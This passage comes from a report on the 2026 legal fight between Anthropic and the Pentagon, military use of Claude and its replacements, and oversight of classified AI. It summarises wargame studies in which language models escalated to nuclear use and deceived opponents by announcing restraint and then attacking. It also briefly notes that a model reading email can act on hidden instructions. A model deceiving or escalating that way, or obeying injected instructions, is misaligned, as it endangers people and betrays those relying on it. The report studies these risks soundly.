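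Their central argument relied on reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks, or enforces limits on its use, can manipulate the product so as to deny some of its functions. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions would not matter.

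Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon needs new versions of its AI systems, and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. That answer is technically correct, and it avoids the weakness in Michael's memo because the risk it describes doesn't depend on secret access to a deployed model. The majority added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But the refusals at the disease-control agency came from the commercial model, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaved in military systems.

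The majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without first studying every contractor's use of Claude. It held that the lack of advance notice had caused no lasting harm, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and lost its request for reconsideration in June. The two judges thought that the president and the secretary of war should weigh the danger of using AI badly against that of a model that stops working during an operation.

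The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and had won a Pentagon contract. Hegseth acted only after the company refused a contract term he considered essential, so the majority concluded that the refusal had caused the designation.

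Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same timeline. The restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the punishment came one day after Amodei criticised the government's position in public. His statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and made a political argument, so the timing alone cannot show which of the two provoked Hegseth. But the government also argued in San Francisco that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the punishment, which made the majority's explanation harder to accept.

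Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have decided the case on the statute alone. The words "otherwise manipulate" follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she interpreted them in light of those terms. In her view, the law covers subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

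The majority has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But under the majority's definition, almost any leading developer could qualify as a supply chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and the secretary would largely choose which to exclude. At the court's hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

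OpenAI's arrangement may fit the majority's definition better than Anthropic's did. Anthropic could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had it, whereas OpenAI says it can update classifiers on a running service. If a classifier blocked a lawful mission, OpenAI would have directly denied the military a function. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement and had no apparent wish to punish OpenAI, but the ruling makes strong technical enforcement legally risky for a supplier that later falls out with the government.

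### The case after September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower purpose. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials also urged the full court to take the case.

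The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the San Francisco decision.

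The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on. Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with military contractors. A supplier that wants to keep limits on lawful military uses can therefore still sell to much of the government. But it risks losing the military as a customer, and it would then have no influence over how soldiers and defence intelligence agencies use AI.

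## 2026: what use in war shows

The military used Claude in the war against Iran while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over what the military could do with it. The campaign began on 28 February, one day after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's technology, and Claude was still running on military networks because of the six-month phase-out. A few officials have described the use of AI in the fighting on the record, one of them under oath, but most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

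### The January raid in Venezuela

The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that American forces had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the 3 January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether Claude was used in any particular operation. The closest thing to official confirmation is a complaint by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, about a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor.

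Nobody has said publicly what Claude did. It might have translated messages, summarised reports on Maduro's movements or helped to plan the assault, and a mistake would have mattered far more in some of these jobs than in others. The raid is reasonable evidence that a commercial model was used in a live operation, but it doesn't show whether the model made the operation safer or more dangerous.

### What the language model does inside Maven

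The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that American commands use to combine intelligence, select targets and direct operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically. Language models came later and work alongside the image recognition and databases. Officers can put questions to them in ordinary English. In Palantir's public demonstrations of its defence software, an operator asks a model what is known about an enemy unit, requests several ways of attacking it, and sends the options to a commander.

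The Washington Post gave the fullest account of Claude's role in Iran. In March it reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That would put Claude close to the decision about what to bomb. But the account does not separate Claude's contribution from Maven's, and Maven could have supplied the coordinates by itself.

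Officials have said less. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, praised "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any. The strongest official evidence comes from a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated under oath that Maven had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He also said that xAI's Grok was now in use within Maven and had greatly increased efficiency. The government was trying to keep the turbines running, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance.

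Some coverage overstated this testimony. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* credited Grok with helping to launch the 2,000 munitions, but Stanley credited Maven as a whole, which had originally run on Claude. He did not specify in his statement what any language model contributed.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds or less. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to check that each target is legitimate is "exceedingly small".

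The rate of strikes does not prove this, however, because officers can review targets long before a strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes planners compiling potential targets in Iran over several years and reportedly adding hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Review time also depends on staffing. If 20 people each worked an eight-hour shift to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. With 200 people, it would get about an hour and a half. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the time they spent, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer.

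### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and the Iranian Red Crescent reported 175.

Outsiders soon learned a good deal about the strike. In *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive*, Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) found signs in commercial satellite images of a precision attack on a military complex next to the school, possibly based on old targeting information. PolitiFact reports that the investigative group Bellingcat matched an Iranian news agency's video to the site and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has among the countries fighting in the war.

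The New York Times (2026) gave the most specific explanation. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door, but it was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still gave Central Command data that coded the building as a military target. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings, and investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had been passed on.

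Later reports added AI to the causes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had blamed outdated intelligence, stale satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. O'Connor cites media reports, sourced to American officials, that also mention ignored warnings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

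These accounts are compatible. If the intelligence agency's file called the building military, Maven could have recommended it while working exactly as Palantir designed it. The software would then have repeated a human error without adding a new one. But a tool that presents a ready target based on a ten-year-old label, with no warning about the label's age, has a serious design weakness even if it has no bugs.

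It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used faulty location data, with no language model involved. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistake faster. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them.

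Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's archived website, which had photographs of the pupils. A feature that checked each target against public websites and recent maps might have flagged the school. But a model on a classified network can search only what someone has brought in, so the isolation that protects secrets could also keep the model from public evidence unless the military regularly imports it.

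### Why nobody outside the Pentagon can settle the question

The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike. On 4 March, Hegseth told reporters that "we're investigating". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed his remark alongside an unnamed official's view that the strike was probably American. A week later, Turse (2026) described a "targeting error" by the US military, although Trump had blamed Iran. Pamuk and Singh (2026) reported that Trump said on 24 June that people might never know who was at fault, and that the Pentagon had raised the investigation to a higher level but acknowledged no preliminary findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also put off a review of the intelligence. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

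By contrast, the Pentagon published a version of its investigation about seven weeks after the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. This gave journalists a document to check, and they later disputed parts of its account.

The table lists what someone would need to determine AI's part in the Minab strike. The last column is an inference from how classified deployments work.

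| Question | Record that would answer it | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Who marked the school as a military target, and when did anyone last check? | The target file and its history of changes | Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command |
| Did Maven propose the school, or only display an existing target? | Maven's activity logs | The military, perhaps with Palantir's help |
| Did Claude summarise or rank the target? | The prompts and answers concerning that site | The military, and perhaps the company hosting the model |
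| Who approved the strike, after how long, and after what warnings? | Approval records and interviews with staff | Pentagon investigators |

Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not determine whether Claude had handled the target at all. In June Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said that because a human makes the final decision, the use had not violated Anthropic's policies (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

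Amodei's second statement goes further than his knowledge allowed. He could describe how the military was supposed to use Claude, but he did not know whether the model was involved, so he could not know how carefully a person had checked its work. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, likewise said in October that he believed a human had made the decision, but he was giving an opinion rather than a firsthand account.

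Even if both men are right, Anthropic's limit would have given little protection. A system that recommends a thousand targets complies with the company's ban on autonomous weapons if a person approves each one, even after only a brief look. To address the kind of failure reported at Minab, a contract that requires human approval would also need to set a standard for the review, such as a maximum age for the intelligence behind each target.

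**Congress.** House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Members can receive classified briefings, so some may know more than they can say. But the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas by itself, and no member can lawfully publish a classified answer just because it is important. Congress therefore could not use the case to show the public whether the rules for military AI needed changing.

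Journalists and researchers used public evidence to establish the type of missile, the history of the building and the probable nationality of the attacker, but they could not see the database entry that described the school. According to Samaa TV, Central Command declined to comment on the entry, and the Defense Intelligence Agency referred reporters to the Pentagon, which also declined. The United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but it could not inspect the American targeting records either.

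Ordinary military secrecy explains most of this, and it would also have applied to a strike planned on paper. A customised model adds another obstacle, because researchers cannot test a version that exists only on classified networks. They can give a public model a file with an old label and a recent photograph to see whether it detects the conflict, but without running that test on the military's tool, they cannot check even in general terms how well it handles stale data.

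### Experiments with simulated crises

Researchers have much better records of how models behave in simulated wars than in real ones. Most of these experiments are about whether to escalate a crisis, rather than whether a building is a school.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

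They scored each action by severity, giving peaceful moves minus 2 points, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at times, often with little warning. GPT-3.5's average score in the scenario without an initial crisis rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent. That result matters for government versions because it suggests that training can restrain a model's choices in war as well as its answers to dangerous questions. It does not show that a modest cut in refusals, like the one Anthropic described for Claude Gov, would make a model more violent.

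The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added them in *Human vs. Machine*, which shares two authors with the earlier study. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played through a fictional US-China crisis in 48 teams. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams facing the same choices, and compared how often people and models selected each action.

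People and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The simulated players also argued too little. When the researchers told a model to play a team of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", its decisions did not change significantly. A commander who used such a model to imagine how different opponents might respond would get much the same answer for each.

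Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each game was a confrontation between two nuclear powers, each led by a model. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

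At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones intended for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. They also deceived each other by announcing restraint and then attacking.

Time limits changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all of them. When it knew the game would end on a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of the time. A military that tested this model only in open-ended exercises would have judged it too timid, and could have been surprised by its escalation in a crisis with an ultimatum.

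The headline figure of 20 games out of 21 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%, even if the games were independent. They were not fully independent, since the same three models played all of them under similar instructions. Payne's simulation also included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the model intended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but they resulted from the rules he wrote, not the models' judgement.

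A game with a winner may encourage escalation. A real president who gives up territory to avoid nuclear war has made a reasonable choice, but a model that does so loses the game and gains nothing. Models are also trained on novels and strategy books in which crises usually get worse, and they may detect that the crisis is simulated and no one will die. These objections weaken any prediction about what a model would do with real weapons, but the results are still relevant because a military that asks a model to role-play an adversary or compare options would be setting it a very similar task.

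The experiments are best for comparing how changing only the deadline, the model or the instructions affects the likelihood of escalation. The experiments can also refute a claim that a model is reliably cautious, since one clear counterexample is enough. They cannot show how likely a nuclear strike would be in a real command, where the people a model advises have other sources, other advisers and their own lives at stake. Payne does not expect governments to hand launch decisions to machines, but he worries that leaders with very little time may come to depend on a model's advice.

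The main gap in all three studies is how much people would rely on such advice. None of them showed a human commander a model's recommendation and measured whether the commander changed course. For a system like Maven, the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give experienced officers target files to review, some with the model's help and some without it, and include a few schools and clinics that still carry old military labels. They would count how many each group caught, then repeat the test with less time per file. The Pentagon could run this test with the model versions its commands use and publish the error rates without disclosing any real targets.

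## May to November 2026: many suppliers and a thinner public record

After falling out with Anthropic over who may limit military use, the Pentagon recruited other companies to supply AI for secret work. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok.

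### The May agreements

Some news reports, including Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), counted seven companies and left out Oracle. The Pentagon's first press release that morning also omitted Oracle. The Pentagon's technology office announced Oracle's agreement on X a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The current version of the release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names all eight companies.

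The agreements cover networks at impact level 6, which handles information up to the secret level, and impact level 7, which is for top secret material. Martin wrote that both handle information up to the secret level, which is wrong for level 7.

The release discloses one contract term, which lets the military put the products to "lawful operational use". It gives no limits, prices or starting dates. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had permission to run their products on classified networks. The release is therefore poor evidence that eight deployments were under way in May.

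The companies also supply different things. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle likewise sells mainly computing services. The other five offer models, though Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released any to the public.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth in July for the full text of all eight agreements. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" term, although she had first asked about its AI contracts in March. She also asked whether all the companies had accepted the same terms and whether any had obtained limits that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

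Warren also asked whether the contract language OpenAI agreed to in February still applied. If the May agreement weakened OpenAI's published clause on tracking Americans with purchased data, the public would have no way of knowing. She is a fierce critic of the administration and called the Iran war illegal in the same letter, but her complaint about the missing terms does not depend on her politics.

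### The move away from Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline for replacing Claude, which Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported, passed in late August. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

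On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that everything involving Palantir, including the Maven targeting system, had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to users, systems or the amount of computing.

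The move was probably complete by early October. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with published weights such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but by Michael's account the last 10% was outside Palantir's work. Sankar also has a commercial reason to describe the change as easy, because he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to switch models.

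Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes every month and the military could have been stuck with a model that fell behind. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He offered no test results, and he had led the negotiations that ended in the break with Anthropic.

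### Whether a supplier can still refuse

Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them. Replacing Claude took about seven months. The next replacement should be faster, because other models already run on the same networks and, according to Sankar, people who build applications there choose which model to use.

The same freedom to switch weakens a supplier's power to prevent a use it considers dangerous. If one developer forbids a task, an officer can give it to another developer's model, so the most permissive contract sets the effective limit. If, for illustration, four developers each had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use and decided independently, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Real companies influence one another, but their refusals would have to be closely coordinated to stop the military from going ahead with that use.

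NVIDIA's published weights make this even harder, because the other developers can withhold only the capability their models have beyond NVIDIA's. That extra capability may matter a lot for difficult tasks but very little for routine ones, such as sorting through location records.

Warren cites a New York Times report that some officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use".

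A supplier may still find it easier to refuse work it objects to, though it can no longer expect its refusal to stop the work. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act made sense only while the military needed Claude. When a replacement is available, the government has less reason to force a company to take part, and the company does not have to worry about leaving soldiers without a tool in the middle of an operation.

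Pressure from staff and the public may matter more than a supplier's bargaining power. OpenAI added its March limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure inside and outside the company, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had just won the work and had little to gain commercially from reopening the terms. Its staff and the public could object because they knew roughly what the contract allowed, but they do not know this about most of the May agreements.

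Using several models could also improve safety, because comparing their answers can expose mistakes. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that people who can compare answers learn that the systems behave differently. She thought the military also needed to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

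Comparing answers from different models takes time. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. That leaves an average of about 14 seconds per strike, too little for one person to ask a second model each question and consider why the answers differ. Unless the software compares the answers automatically, having a choice of models does more to protect the Pentagon from problems with a supplier than to prevent errors.

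### GenAI.mil

Most military users of commercial AI do office work on an unclassified platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added soon.

The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and Grok and ChatGPT took almost nine months to reach the Pentagon's generative AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported their arrival on 31 August. By then, the Pentagon had cleared all three products for impact level 5, which allows sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, offered chat, file handling, shared projects and customised assistants for jobs such as filling in travel forms. Other features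 would come "over time".

The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly and then levelled off. The War Department counted 1.3 million by 1 May. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives a figure of almost 1.7 million by early July. The figure was still 1.7 million in late September, when a senior official estimated that about half a million were "power users" who used the tools almost every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports that only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when Trump returned to office, mostly through models the military had built itself.

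These figures are a poor guide to how useful the platform is. The War Department said users had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 70 for each of the 1.3 million users, or roughly three a week. Many of them had probably tried it just a few times. Warren objected that the Pentagon cited only the quantity of use as evidence of success. The number of users doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or saved anyone time.

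Some officials found the tools less capable than what they could buy themselves. One told Vincent in September that they could do as much work in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. The official could not use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it. The complaint about agents is puzzling because the War Department had already boasted of "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform. The official may have meant agents that can operate other programs, or may have lacked permission to use the agent-building tool.

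This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares whole products more than the models inside them, but it fits a pattern of government users getting AI later than the public. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos received OpenAI's o3 after the public already had GPT-5, and soldiers on GenAI.mil waited most of a year for a version of ChatGPT with some features missing. Some of the delay may be worthwhile, because a model that reads an inbox can encounter hidden instructions in a hostile email and, if it is connected to other software, act on them.

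Officials planned to extend the models to the military's secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict secrets to an approved list of people. A shortage of computing power may slow this down. Stanley warned in September that "we don't have the capacity", and wanted the department to choose models sized for each job. Many users would then get a smaller model than the best one on public sale.

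Most of the military did not get better AI than the public in 2026 by using a government version. The fear that a state will use a monopoly on the best models to dominate everyone else applies to a few agencies with special access, such as the National Security Agency with Mythos Preview, and hardly at all to the more than a million people using AI to draft memos. But the wider military has secret data, weapons and the legal power to use them, which the public lacks, and an ordinary model connected to these can do serious harm.

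### The Super Intelligence Office

In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. Under the order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had signed the 2025 contracts with Anthropic and its rivals, became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the new term does not change existing regulations or mark any technical advance.

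The office also redesigned its website, and by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and their positions. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. An unnamed source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran it and that several other senior posts were empty.

Without the name of whoever runs Maven, reporters and companies do not know whom to ask, and outsiders cannot tell whether the job is vacant. Someone has to decide which models Maven uses, how to test them and what warnings its operators see, and its part in the Minab school strike was still in dispute. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail". Missing names are still a small loss compared with missing contracts, and Congress can ask for the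 names.

Officers can choose among several developers' models inside Maven, but only Palantir supplies the platform, which the Pentagon is turning into a permanent programme. Replacing Palantir could be harder than replacing Claude was, because the data, the procedures and the training of thousands of staff are built around its software.

### Who can inspect classified use

Several institutions can examine how the American government uses AI, but secrecy limits each of them. The table describes the main American checks and the EU's AI Act.

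| Check | What it covers | Main gap for classified AI |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Secret programmes, budgets and contracts | The majority usually controls subpoenas, and the Pentagon may brief only a few leaders on the most sensitive programmes |
| Pentagon inspector general | Records and staff throughout the department | The secretary can block inquiries into operational plans or intelligence |
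| Courts | Disputes brought by someone with a concrete injury | People can seldom prove that a secret system affected them, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Mainly civilian agencies | They omit national security systems, and the Pentagon need not list its uses individually |
| Freedom of Information Act requests | Records held by federal agencies | Agencies can withhold classified records and companies' confidential information |
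| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used in the EU | It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

Congress has the most power, because its committees can see secret material and refuse to fund a programme. Its oversight is weakest for special access programmes, because federal law lets the defence secretary leave some of them out of the usual reports and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those legislators may not be able to consult staff who understand AI, or even tell colleagues that a problem exists. Once frontier models run inside such programmes, as the Pentagon intends, a few members of Congress may be the only outside check on them.

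The Pentagon's inspector general has investigators and can interview staff, so the office is better suited than a committee to find out how a model was used. The Inspector General Act requires the secretary to give Congress reasons for blocking an inquiry, which makes an outright refusal politically damaging. A president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, when he removed more than a dozen others as well.

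Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if an agency refuses, but judges usually defer to officials on what needs to stay secret. An agency may also decline to confirm that a record exists. If someone requested one of the May agreements, the agency could withhold some passages as classified and others as the supplier's commercial secrets.

Agencies have to publish inventories without waiting for a request, but the exemption for national security systems removes most of the uses that could contribute to a catastrophe. Biden's 2024 framework had at least required a yearly list for the White House, but Trump withdrew it.

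The public has learned more from the courts than from any of these, largely by accident. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed private emails, the wording of its restrictions and the fact that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. But the judges were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, and the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon, which Reuters reported in September, did not assess whether the military was using AI safely. This record also exists only because a large company had lost business and was willing to sue. Suppliers that accept the government's terms don't have that reason to reveal them, so the May agreements are likely to leave a thinner public record than the Anthropic dispute did.

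The AI Act, the main European law on AI safety, does not fill the gap because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act still covers a public chatbot even if soldiers also use it. It does not cover a version sold only to armed forces, however dangerous, and would not cover one that Mistral adapted solely for the French military.

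### The annual defence bill

Congress's best opportunity to change these arrangements is the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. The 2026 act, passed in December 2025, dealt mostly with how officials should assess AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it created a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and required a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon must also write department-wide guidelines for buying models.

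Another section covers public models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that agencies host in classified environments. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness among the qualities that the required testing standards must address. These standards could supply some of the missing evidence about government versions, but only if agencies publish the results or give them to people who can. The act also specifies that its provisions do not authorise officials to make a company "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". That protects developers from pressure over political bias, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about permitted uses.

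Proposals for 2027 address the disputed uses more directly. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying this would be a "big change". The present directive covers weapons, so software that recommends a target for an officer to approve can fall outside its testing requirements, even if the officer almost always agrees. The Pentagon would be making the change while carrying out Trump's June order to update the directive, and the two sets of instructions might conflict.

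Representative Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment in June that also deals with surveillance. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) lists risks from systems that select, recommend or engage targets without meaningful human control, and from AI used to track or profile people in ways that raise Fourth Amendment questions. The word "recommend" would cover a system like Maven. But submitting an amendment does not make it part of the bill, and listing these risks is a much weaker step than forbidding the uses.

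In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to restrain the Pentagon's power over policy after disagreements about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Congress was still negotiating in early December, so the proposed rules on target selection were not yet law.

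## April and May 2026: a model given to the state and withheld from the public

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude, one of its agencies was using Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model that the public could not get. Unlike most government products of the previous two years, Mythos Preview had no close public equivalent. It therefore offers the best evidence so far on whether a developer reduces risk by giving a model to a state and withholding it from almost everyone else.

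Before it announced Mythos, Anthropic privately warned senior American officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March. On 7 April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It launched Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

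### How dangerous the model was

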